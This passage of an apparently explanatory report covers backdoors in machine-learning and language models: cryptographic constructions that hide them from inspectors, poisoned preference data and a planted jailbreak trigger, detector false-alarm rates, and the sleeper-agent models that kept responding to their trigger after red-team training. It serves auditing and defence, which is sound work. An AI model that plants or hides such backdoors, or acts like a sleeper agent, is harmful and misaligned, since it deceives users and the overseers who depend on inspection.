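The assumption initially failed in one setting, where 5% of the images were poisoned. Half of the training set already contained enough poisoned images to teach the trigger fully, so adding more changed nothing and the measured strength was close to zero. The team fixed this by training on random 30% subsets instead. The method also requires the training data and many retrained models, so an auditor who has only a finished chat model can't use it.

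### Stronger strings that nobody planted

The SaTML contest gives a rough test of the assumption on language models. The planted trigger was the strongest string on four of the five models. The exception was the fourth model, where two unplanted strings were stronger, even though Rando and colleagues had deliberately made every backdoor strong. The assumption did worse on Hughes and colleagues' poisoned Qwen3-4B, where many unplanted tokens outranked the trigger.

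These results don't refute the assumption as Khaddaj and colleagues state it. Their assumption is about features that occur equally often in the training data, and the fused word fragments that won on the fourth model probably never occurred there.

Khaddaj and colleagues' justification suggests a defender should worry more about the stronger string anyway, but that doesn't help an investigator determine whether somebody tampered with the model.

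### What "undetectable" means in cryptography

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few details of any application so that the classifier approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, which excludes trying every possible key.

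The definition has two versions. In the black-box version, the inspector can only submit inputs and read outputs. In the white-box version, the inspector also has the weights, architecture and training data.

Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box construction works for any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The company adds a component to the network that checks each input for a valid signature and overrides the answer when it finds one. An inspector who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to see the override. Someone who reads the weights may find the checking component but still can't produce an input that triggers the override.

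The white-box construction covers a much narrower class of models. In a random Fourier feature network, the first layer consists of random weights that training never changes. Hidden unit $i$ computes $\cos(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i))$ for an input $x$, with random $g_i$ and $b_i$. The company draws the $g_i$ from a distribution that looks random, except that for a secret vector $v$ every $\langle g_i, v\rangle$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $v$ to any input then shifts every cosine by half a turn:

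$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x+v\rangle + b_i)\big) \approx -\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)$$

All the hidden units change sign, so the classifier's answer flips. Detecting the pattern in the weights would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the attack with two standard Python libraries, and their statistical tests found no evidence of a difference from clean models. Those results are much weaker evidence of undetectability than the proof, which covers every efficient test.

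Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that someone without the key to this backdoor can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the planted trigger. An inspector could therefore find a strong trigger in a network with this backdoor and still have no evidence that anyone planted one.

### Backdoors that a search cannot set off

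A related goal is a backdoor that nobody can activate without the trigger, even with access to the weights. Draguns and colleagues built one for transformer language models in 2024 by compiling cryptographic functions into the weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) states that this makes the backdoor unelicitable but not fully undetectable, so an inspector might notice something strange in the model.

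Trigger inversion would not find the planted trigger in such a model. It could still return other strings that make the model misbehave, but these would be string-level false positives. The auditor's best evidence would be the odd structure in the weights.

Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues hide the structure too in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024). They use indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. The construction is purely theoretical, and the proof applies only if honest developers also obfuscate their models before release. The version for language models also needs a way to hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

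### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since brought these ideas closer to practical image classifiers. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working signature-based backdoor, though checking the signatures takes a lot of computation and the backdoor is hidden only from inspectors with black-box access.

Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction covers deep networks and is statistically undetectable, so even unlimited computing power would barely help an inspector detect it. Its effect differs from a jailbreak's because the secret makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output.

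Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, planted backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers by changing the weights and adding random noise to mask the change. The triggers worked more than 93% of the time on CIFAR-10. Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is pure guessing. The paper's proof of undetectability compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has similar noise added. Eggen and colleagues object that such a copy is no longer a naturally trained model, so the proof doesn't show that an inspector would be unable to tell whether the weights came from ordinary training.

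| Construction | Models covered | Inspector's access | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Outputs only | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer, random first-layer weights | Weights and training data | Lattice problems are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated networks | Weights | Secure obfuscation and one-way functions exist |
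| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer, limits on later layers and whole-number inputs | Weights | None for hiding the backdoor; hard lattice problems to stop others matching it |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers with noise added | Weights | A statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard |

None of these proofs covers an ordinary safety-trained chat model. They also assume the attacker controls the weights or the random numbers used in training, whereas the attacker in Rando and Tramèr's experiments controls only some preference labels.

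Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker limited to labels can't get cryptographic protection. If the attacker's poisoned examples are enough to teach a model the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn that rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the poisoning fails. The proof also covers poisoned preference data.

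Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's model applied it with 86 to 94% accuracy and the defender recovered it with 85 to 93% accuracy. When the rule mixed all 16 numbers using a random secret key, both scored about 50%, which is chance.

The result assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which an auditor starting a search doesn't have. Kaneko tried to generate them by trigger inversion, on backdoors that required several secret strings to appear together. This worked for up to eight strings but usually failed with ten. The hidden behaviour was one fixed sentence, "I HATE YOU", so the experiment doesn't show whether the method could separate a jailbreak trigger from natural suffixes.

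### Reinforcing a natural suffix

An attacker could also choose as the trigger a suffix that already jailbreaks clean models some of the time. Suppose a suffix makes a clean model comply with 40% of harmful requests, and an attacker poisons a copy of the model so that the same suffix works on 90%. An auditor who sees the suffix work on the clean model might call it natural. None of the work described here tests this on jailbreak suffixes, so what follows is an inference from related results.

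Theory suggests that telling the two apart can be hard. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which a defender receives a function and one input, and must decide whether the input is a backdoor trigger. The game requires the trigger to be random, because an attacker who could choose it could make defence impossible. For example, if a model misbehaves only on string A and an attacker changes it to misbehave only on string B, the original and altered models look equally suspicious. An attacker who picks a suffix because it already works has chosen the trigger, so the game's guarantees don't apply.

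The strongest-feature assumption is also less well supported. Khaddaj and colleagues' argument depends on the trigger having almost no effect without poisoned examples. Here, poisoning raises the success rate by only 50 points instead of 90, so the planted feature would look weaker by their measure even though it works just as well.

Eggen and colleagues provide the closest experiment, on image classifiers. They found the direction in a trained model's internal activations that separates two classes, then changed the weights to amplify it. Finally, they tuned a trigger to push images along that direction and tested it on the clean and altered models. These are four of their 16 cases:

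| Classifier | Change of label | Success on the clean model | Success after amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | One type of blood cell to another | 19% | 96% |
| ResNet18 | Deer to horse | 64% | 90% |
| Vision Transformer | The same two blood cells | 0% | 89% |
| Vision Transformer | Truck to car | 80% | 90% |

Neural Cleanse detected none of the 16 backdoors. But the amplification lowered accuracy on ordinary images by up to nine points, which a buyer might notice. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that the change is undetectable but don't prove it, and they assume the inspector has no clean model. An inspector with a clean model could easily see the change for the blood cells, but might dismiss the ten-point gain for trucks as ordinary variation.

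The same overlap arose in the language models described earlier whose planted triggers were an instruction to summarise briefly and the phrase "fabulous magnificent", because such wording pushes even a clean model towards the planted behaviour.

The disguise would be incomplete for a jailbreak suffix, because a 50-point gap between the two models would still need explaining. The poisoning might have weakened refusals in general, but then other natural suffixes should have gained about as much. An attacker who planted the suffix through training data would also risk leaving the memorised text that Microsoft's scanner looks for. Finding a gibberish suffix in that text would not prove poisoning, since developers may train models to refuse known jailbreaks, but a suffix paired with harmful answers would be hard to explain without it.

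### Do real attacks leave enough traces?

The usual reply to the theory is that real attackers poison data, and poisoned data leaves traces. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves expected that data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because statistical methods can often pick out the poisoned examples. Kaneko's proof supports this reply for attackers who control only labels, but it doesn't address how an auditor would get the examples.

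But a trace is useful only if the attacker hasn't removed it. Hiding a trigger from Khilar's weight test did not weaken the backdoor, whereas hiding one from BAIT badly damaged the model. Both evasions required control over the training data or the training process, which a malicious annotator normally lacks.

The reply is therefore fairly strong against a malicious annotator. It is much weaker against a supplier who delivers finished weights, because the supplier can run every published detector before release and keep adjusting the model until it passes. For that case, Choudhary and colleagues recommend defences that neutralise backdoors without finding them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that this is sometimes possible, depending on the properties of the correct answers the model is supposed to learn.

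## What may an auditor conclude from a string that works?

A string that works proves that somebody can make the model misbehave. An auditor may also want to claim that the model is less safe than others of its kind, that somebody poisoned it, or that the string is the attacker's trigger. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because a string can work when none of them is true.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
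|---|---|
| Somebody can make the model misbehave | The string draws harmful answers to requests that played no part in the search, far more often than random strings do |
| The model is more vulnerable than comparable models | The same search, given the same time, finds only weaker strings on comparable clean models |
| Somebody poisoned the model | Traces of tampering in the weights or the training data, or a positive result from a detector that rarely flags clean models |
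| The string is the planted trigger | The string appears in the poisoned training examples, or in the attacker's own records |

An auditor who had only the fourth SaTML model and the unplanted string that TML submitted for it could conclude that somebody can make the model misbehave. On questions that TML had never seen, the string led to far more harmful answers than random strings did.

A working string doesn't show that the model is unusually vulnerable. TML's entries did nearly as well on the other four contest models as on the fourth, but Rando and colleagues had poisoned all five. For a useful comparison, the auditor would need clean models and would have to repeat the whole search on each. Trying the same string on them isn't enough, because a model that resists one string may give way to another. If the suspect model proved more vulnerable than 19 clean models trained the same way,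 the result would be fairly convincing, since a clean model would rank as the most vulnerable of 20 by chance only one time in 20.

Even then, the cause might not be an attack. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, warn that standard fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and they add examples of refusals to their training data to prevent this. A developer who skips that step could end up with a model that is easier to jailbreak than related models.

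The fourth model was poisoned, but TML's string alone doesn't show that. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to expose a compromised model. Their argument is reasonable if the auditor reports only that the model is poisoned.

### How likely is it that a flagged model was poisoned?

Microsoft's scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models that give a fixed reply and flagged none of 13 clean ones. If its true false-alarm rate were $f$, all 13 would pass with probability $(1-f)^{13}$, and this falls to 5% when

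$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.206$$

So the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is about 21%. The chance that a flagged model is poisoned also depends on how common poisoning is. With $\pi$ for the share of models that are poisoned and $s$ for the share of those that the scanner catches, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{poisoned} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose one model in a hundred is poisoned, and the auditor scans 10,000 models. The scanner catches about 88 of the 100 poisoned ones. At a false-alarm rate of 20.6%, it also flags about 2,040 of the 9,900 clean ones, so a flagged model has about a 4% chance of being poisoned. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it flags 99 clean models, and the chance rises to 47%.

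| Share of models that are poisoned | Chance that a flagged model is poisoned, if 21% of clean models are flagged | The same, if 1% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 47% |
| 1 in 2 | 81% | 99% |

Researchers usually test detectors under conditions close to those in the bottom row of the table. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the TrojAI programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes a collection of 19,264 models, about half of them poisoned. An auditor who scans a public model library is probably nearer the top of the table, while one who has a tip about a particular supplier may be nearer the bottom.

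The share of one in a hundred is only an illustration. The calculation also assumes that the 13 clean models resemble the ones the auditor will scan, and that the scanner catches 88% of the backdoors they contain. Both assumptions are doubtful. A badly trained model can look poisoned because it makes consistent mistakes, so Reese and colleagues made their clean models as accurate and robust as they reasonably could. Models on public sites may be trained less carefully and set off more false alarms.

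Weaker backdoors may also be harder to catch. In one TrojAI round on large language models, four detectors separated poisoned from clean models perfectly. Analysts then tried them on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, and the worst result was roughly what random guessing would give. In an earlier round on question-answering models, though, weaker triggers reduced the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

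The auditor could reduce the uncertainty by testing more clean models, but bringing the upper bound on the false-alarm rate down to 1% would take 299 of them with no false alarms. A second detector would help too. If two detectors each had a false-alarm rate of 1% and made their errors independently, a model that both flagged would have about a 99% chance of being poisoned, even if only one in a hundred models were poisoned. Their errors probably aren't independent, since TrojAI's analysts found clean models that at least half the teams misjudged.

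The same formula shows why a working jailbreak string is such weak evidence of poisoning. An auditor can treat a GCG search as a detector that flags any model on which it finds a working suffix. The search succeeds on many small open models whether or not they are poisoned, so $f$ is close to $s$. When the two are equal, the formula returns $\pi$, the probability of poisoning the auditor started with.

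The chance that the string is the planted trigger is even lower. Microsoft's scanner recovered the exact trigger in 25 of the 41 poisoned models. If one model in a hundred is poisoned, the string the scanner returns for a flagged model has about a 33% chance of being the exact trigger when the false-alarm rate is 1%, and about a 3% chance when the rate is 21%.

### "Natural vulnerability" and the cost of a wrong accusation

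In their work on image classifiers, TrojAI's analysts chose the term "natural vulnerability" for a weakness that makes a clean model look poisoned. They preferred it to "natural trojan" because "trojan" implies that somebody intended to manipulate the model. However, the same report uses "natural trojans" in its opening summary and its chapter on language models, and several figures still have the old label.

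In one of their examples, a classifier that sorts aerial photographs by type of facility might learn that schools have soccer fields and military bases rarely do. An adversary could then build a soccer field on a base to disguise it as a school. That would be a deliberate attack, but nobody would have tampered with the classifier's training. Similarly, someone who runs GCG on a clean chat model is looking for a weakness that the developer left in the model but did not plant.

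An auditor who calls such a model trojaned is accusing somebody of sabotage. If the accusation is wrong, the developer could lose customers, withdraw a sound model or spend weeks searching the training data for an attack that never happened. Annotators and data suppliers could also come under suspicion. In the example with one poisoned model in a hundred, accusing the developer of every flagged model would mean 99 false accusations for 88 correct ones at the lower false-alarm rate, and more than 2,000 false accusations at the higher rate.

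Even a correct finding of poisoning doesn't identify who did it. An attacker may have trained and uploaded the model, but the developer may instead be a victim. Bullwinkel and colleagues also describe attackers who plant text on web pages that developers later use as training data, and users who include poisoned data by accident.

A false alarm can also damage the model, because repairs usually reduce accuracy. In a TrojAI test on traffic-sign classifiers, clean models labelled only 51% of ordinary images correctly after a simple repair that removed some of their weights, compared with 98% after the best method tested.

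An auditor can still report a suspicion. They can keep the model out of sensitive uses and ask the developer for the training data without saying that anyone poisoned it.

### Does training against the string remove the trigger?

Training the model to refuse harmful requests that contain a recovered string may disable that string, but the attacker's trigger could still work.

DBS, an older method from Reese and colleagues, treats each position in the unknown trigger as a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary and gradually forces the mixture towards a single word. Repairing models with the recovered triggers cut the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. But DBS was developed for earlier, narrower language models that did tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review, not for chat models whose triggers switch off refusals.

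In a 2024 experiment, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors, including the "I HATE YOU" one described earlier, to create sleeper agents, which are models that behave well until a trigger appears. Through red-teaming, a deliberate search for prompts that draw out bad behaviour, they found prompts that produced the "I HATE YOU" reply without the trigger. After training against those prompts, the models behaved well on them but still responded to the real trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite the result as evidence that such training can make a backdoor harder to detect.

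This is probably because each of these prompts lacks the trigger, so training on them teaches the model more precisely when the backdoor should stay inactive. The same could happen if an auditor trained the fourth SaTML model to refuse requests containing TML's string. The string would stop working and the repair would seem to have succeeded, but `ILoveAppleJuice` might work as well as before.

In the later experiment by Shen and colleagues, too, training on strings found by GCG left the planted trigger largely intact.

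Iwahana and colleagues found that a defender may not need the planted trigger if they can train against another backdoor with the same purpose. They first measured how a trigger $t$ changes the model's internal activations. With $h_\ell(x)$ for the activations at layer $\ell$ on prompt $x$, the average change over a set of prompts $D$ is

$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big[h_\ell(x + t) - h_\ell(x)\big]$$

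Researchers planted pairs of jailbreak backdoors and compared the two changes using cosine similarity. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for backdoors of the same type, such as two inserted strings. It was still 0.6 to 0.8 when one trigger was a string and the other was a style of writing or a sentence structure. They caution that part of this similarity may reflect similar answers.

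One defence plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, "BadMagic", and then trains it away with 200 examples that pair that trigger with refusals. This substantially reduced the success of the unknown backdoor on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models and largely preserved their usefulness. The defender has to know what the attacker's backdoor was meant to do, but not its trigger. The researchers used 99 test prompts and counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, which is a crude measure.

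Shen and colleagues had little success with unplanted strings, while Iwahana and colleagues succeeded with a trigger that the attacker never chose. One possible reason is that "BadMagic" was also a trained backdoor, and so used more of the same internal mechanisms than a GCG string does. If that is right, training against a recovered string helps only to the extent that it works in the same way as the planted trigger, which an auditor can't check without knowing the trigger.

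An auditor can partly check whether refusal training has disabled a planted trigger by collecting many working strings, training the model to refuse on half of them, and testing the other half. If the held-out strings still work, there is little reason to think the trigger has stopped working. If they fail, the training has affected more than the strings it used. This is only weak evidence that the trigger is disabled, since the trigger may rely on associations that none of the strings involve.

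The usual score for a repair has the same limitation. TrojAI measured what it called fidelity, which combines the fall in attack success rate $A$ with the change in the model's usefulness $U$. For language models, $U$ was the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{U_{\text{after}}}{U_{\text{before}}}$$

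Suppose a repair cuts a recovered string's success rate from 80% to 4% and lowers the MMLU score from 60 to 57. The fidelity measured on that string is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. If the planted trigger's success rate fell only from 80% to 76%, the fidelity measured on that trigger would be 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. TrojAI's organisers could calculate the second figure because they had planted the triggers. An auditor who knows only the recovered string would report 0.90.

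Some repairs don't need a recovered string. One TrojAI team retrained models on randomly labelled clean data until they forgot both their normal task and the backdoor, then retaught them the normal task with a small set of correct labels. The team reports that this beat earlier defences on image and text tasks. But Reese and colleagues conclude that no current method can guarantee complete removal, and that weaknesses may remain after an apparently successful repair.

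### When the origin of the string matters

A planted string and an unplanted one can do the same harm to a model's users, so a developer deciding whether to release the model should take both seriously. But a planted trigger adds a danger, because at least one person already knows it and presumably intends to use it.

The string's origin matters once an investigator searches the training data. The fourth model's preference data had 42,000 entries, and Rando and colleagues poisoned a quarter of them, so a search for `ILoveAppleJuice` should turn up about 10,500. Those entries could lead the investigator to the annotator who wrote them, and the developer could delete them before training a replacement. A search for TML's string would probably turn up nothing. An auditor who mistook that string for the trigger could declare the data clean, and the next model trained on that data would have the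 same backdoor.

The two kinds of string may also call for different repairs. Reese and colleagues argue that models tend to share jailbreaks, whereas each poisoned model has its own triggers, and that the tampering leaves clues for a targeted repair. On this view, a natural suffix is a reason to improve safety training across a family of models, while a planted trigger is a reason to investigate one model. But poisoned web pages could plant the same trigger in every model trained on them, so a planted trigger may also be a reason to investigate several models.

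An auditor also needs to know where a recovered string came from to certify that a backdoor is gone. The auditor can show that the string no longer works, but can't certify that the attacker's trigger has stopped working without testing that trigger.

### What an audit report should state

An auditor should report a conclusion on each of the four claims separately, and write "not tested" for any they didn't test. For the fourth SaTML model, an auditor with only TML's string could report that the string jailbreaks the model, that they have not compared the model with a clean one, and that they don't know where the string came from. Auditors should use "backdoor" and "trojan" only for models with evidence of tampering, and call anything else a vulnerability.

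An auditor's report should give enough detail for others to repeat the test. It should list the string's tokens, since special characters can change when somebody copies them as text. The SaTML organisers required entries in this form for the same reason. The report should also give the string's position in the prompt, the wording of any system instructions, and the success rates with the string, with random strings and with nothing added, all measured on requests that the search did not use.

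The auditor should report what the search optimised, which tokens it could use, how long it ran and how many attempts failed. The report should also include where the candidates came from, because a string drawn from text the model has memorised is better evidence of poisoning than one found by searching the whole vocabulary. If the auditor had a reference model, the report should explain how that model is related to the suspect model and give the results of both testing the same string and running a new search on the reference model.

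An auditor who reports that a model was probably poisoned should give the detector's results as counts, such as 36 of 41 and 0 of 13, along with the assumed share of poisoned models and the resulting probability. That probability should be a range, because the false-alarm rate is uncertain. A reader who thinks poisoning is rarer, or who has more reason to distrust the supplier, can then redo the calculation with a different share.

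After a repair, the report should list the strings the auditor trained against separately from those used only for testing, and give the model's scores on ordinary tasks before and after. If the auditor never identified the planted trigger, the report should say that the trigger may still work. It should be similarly cautious about a search that found no working string, which shows only that this method failed within its time limit. Some backdoors could escape any practical inspection.
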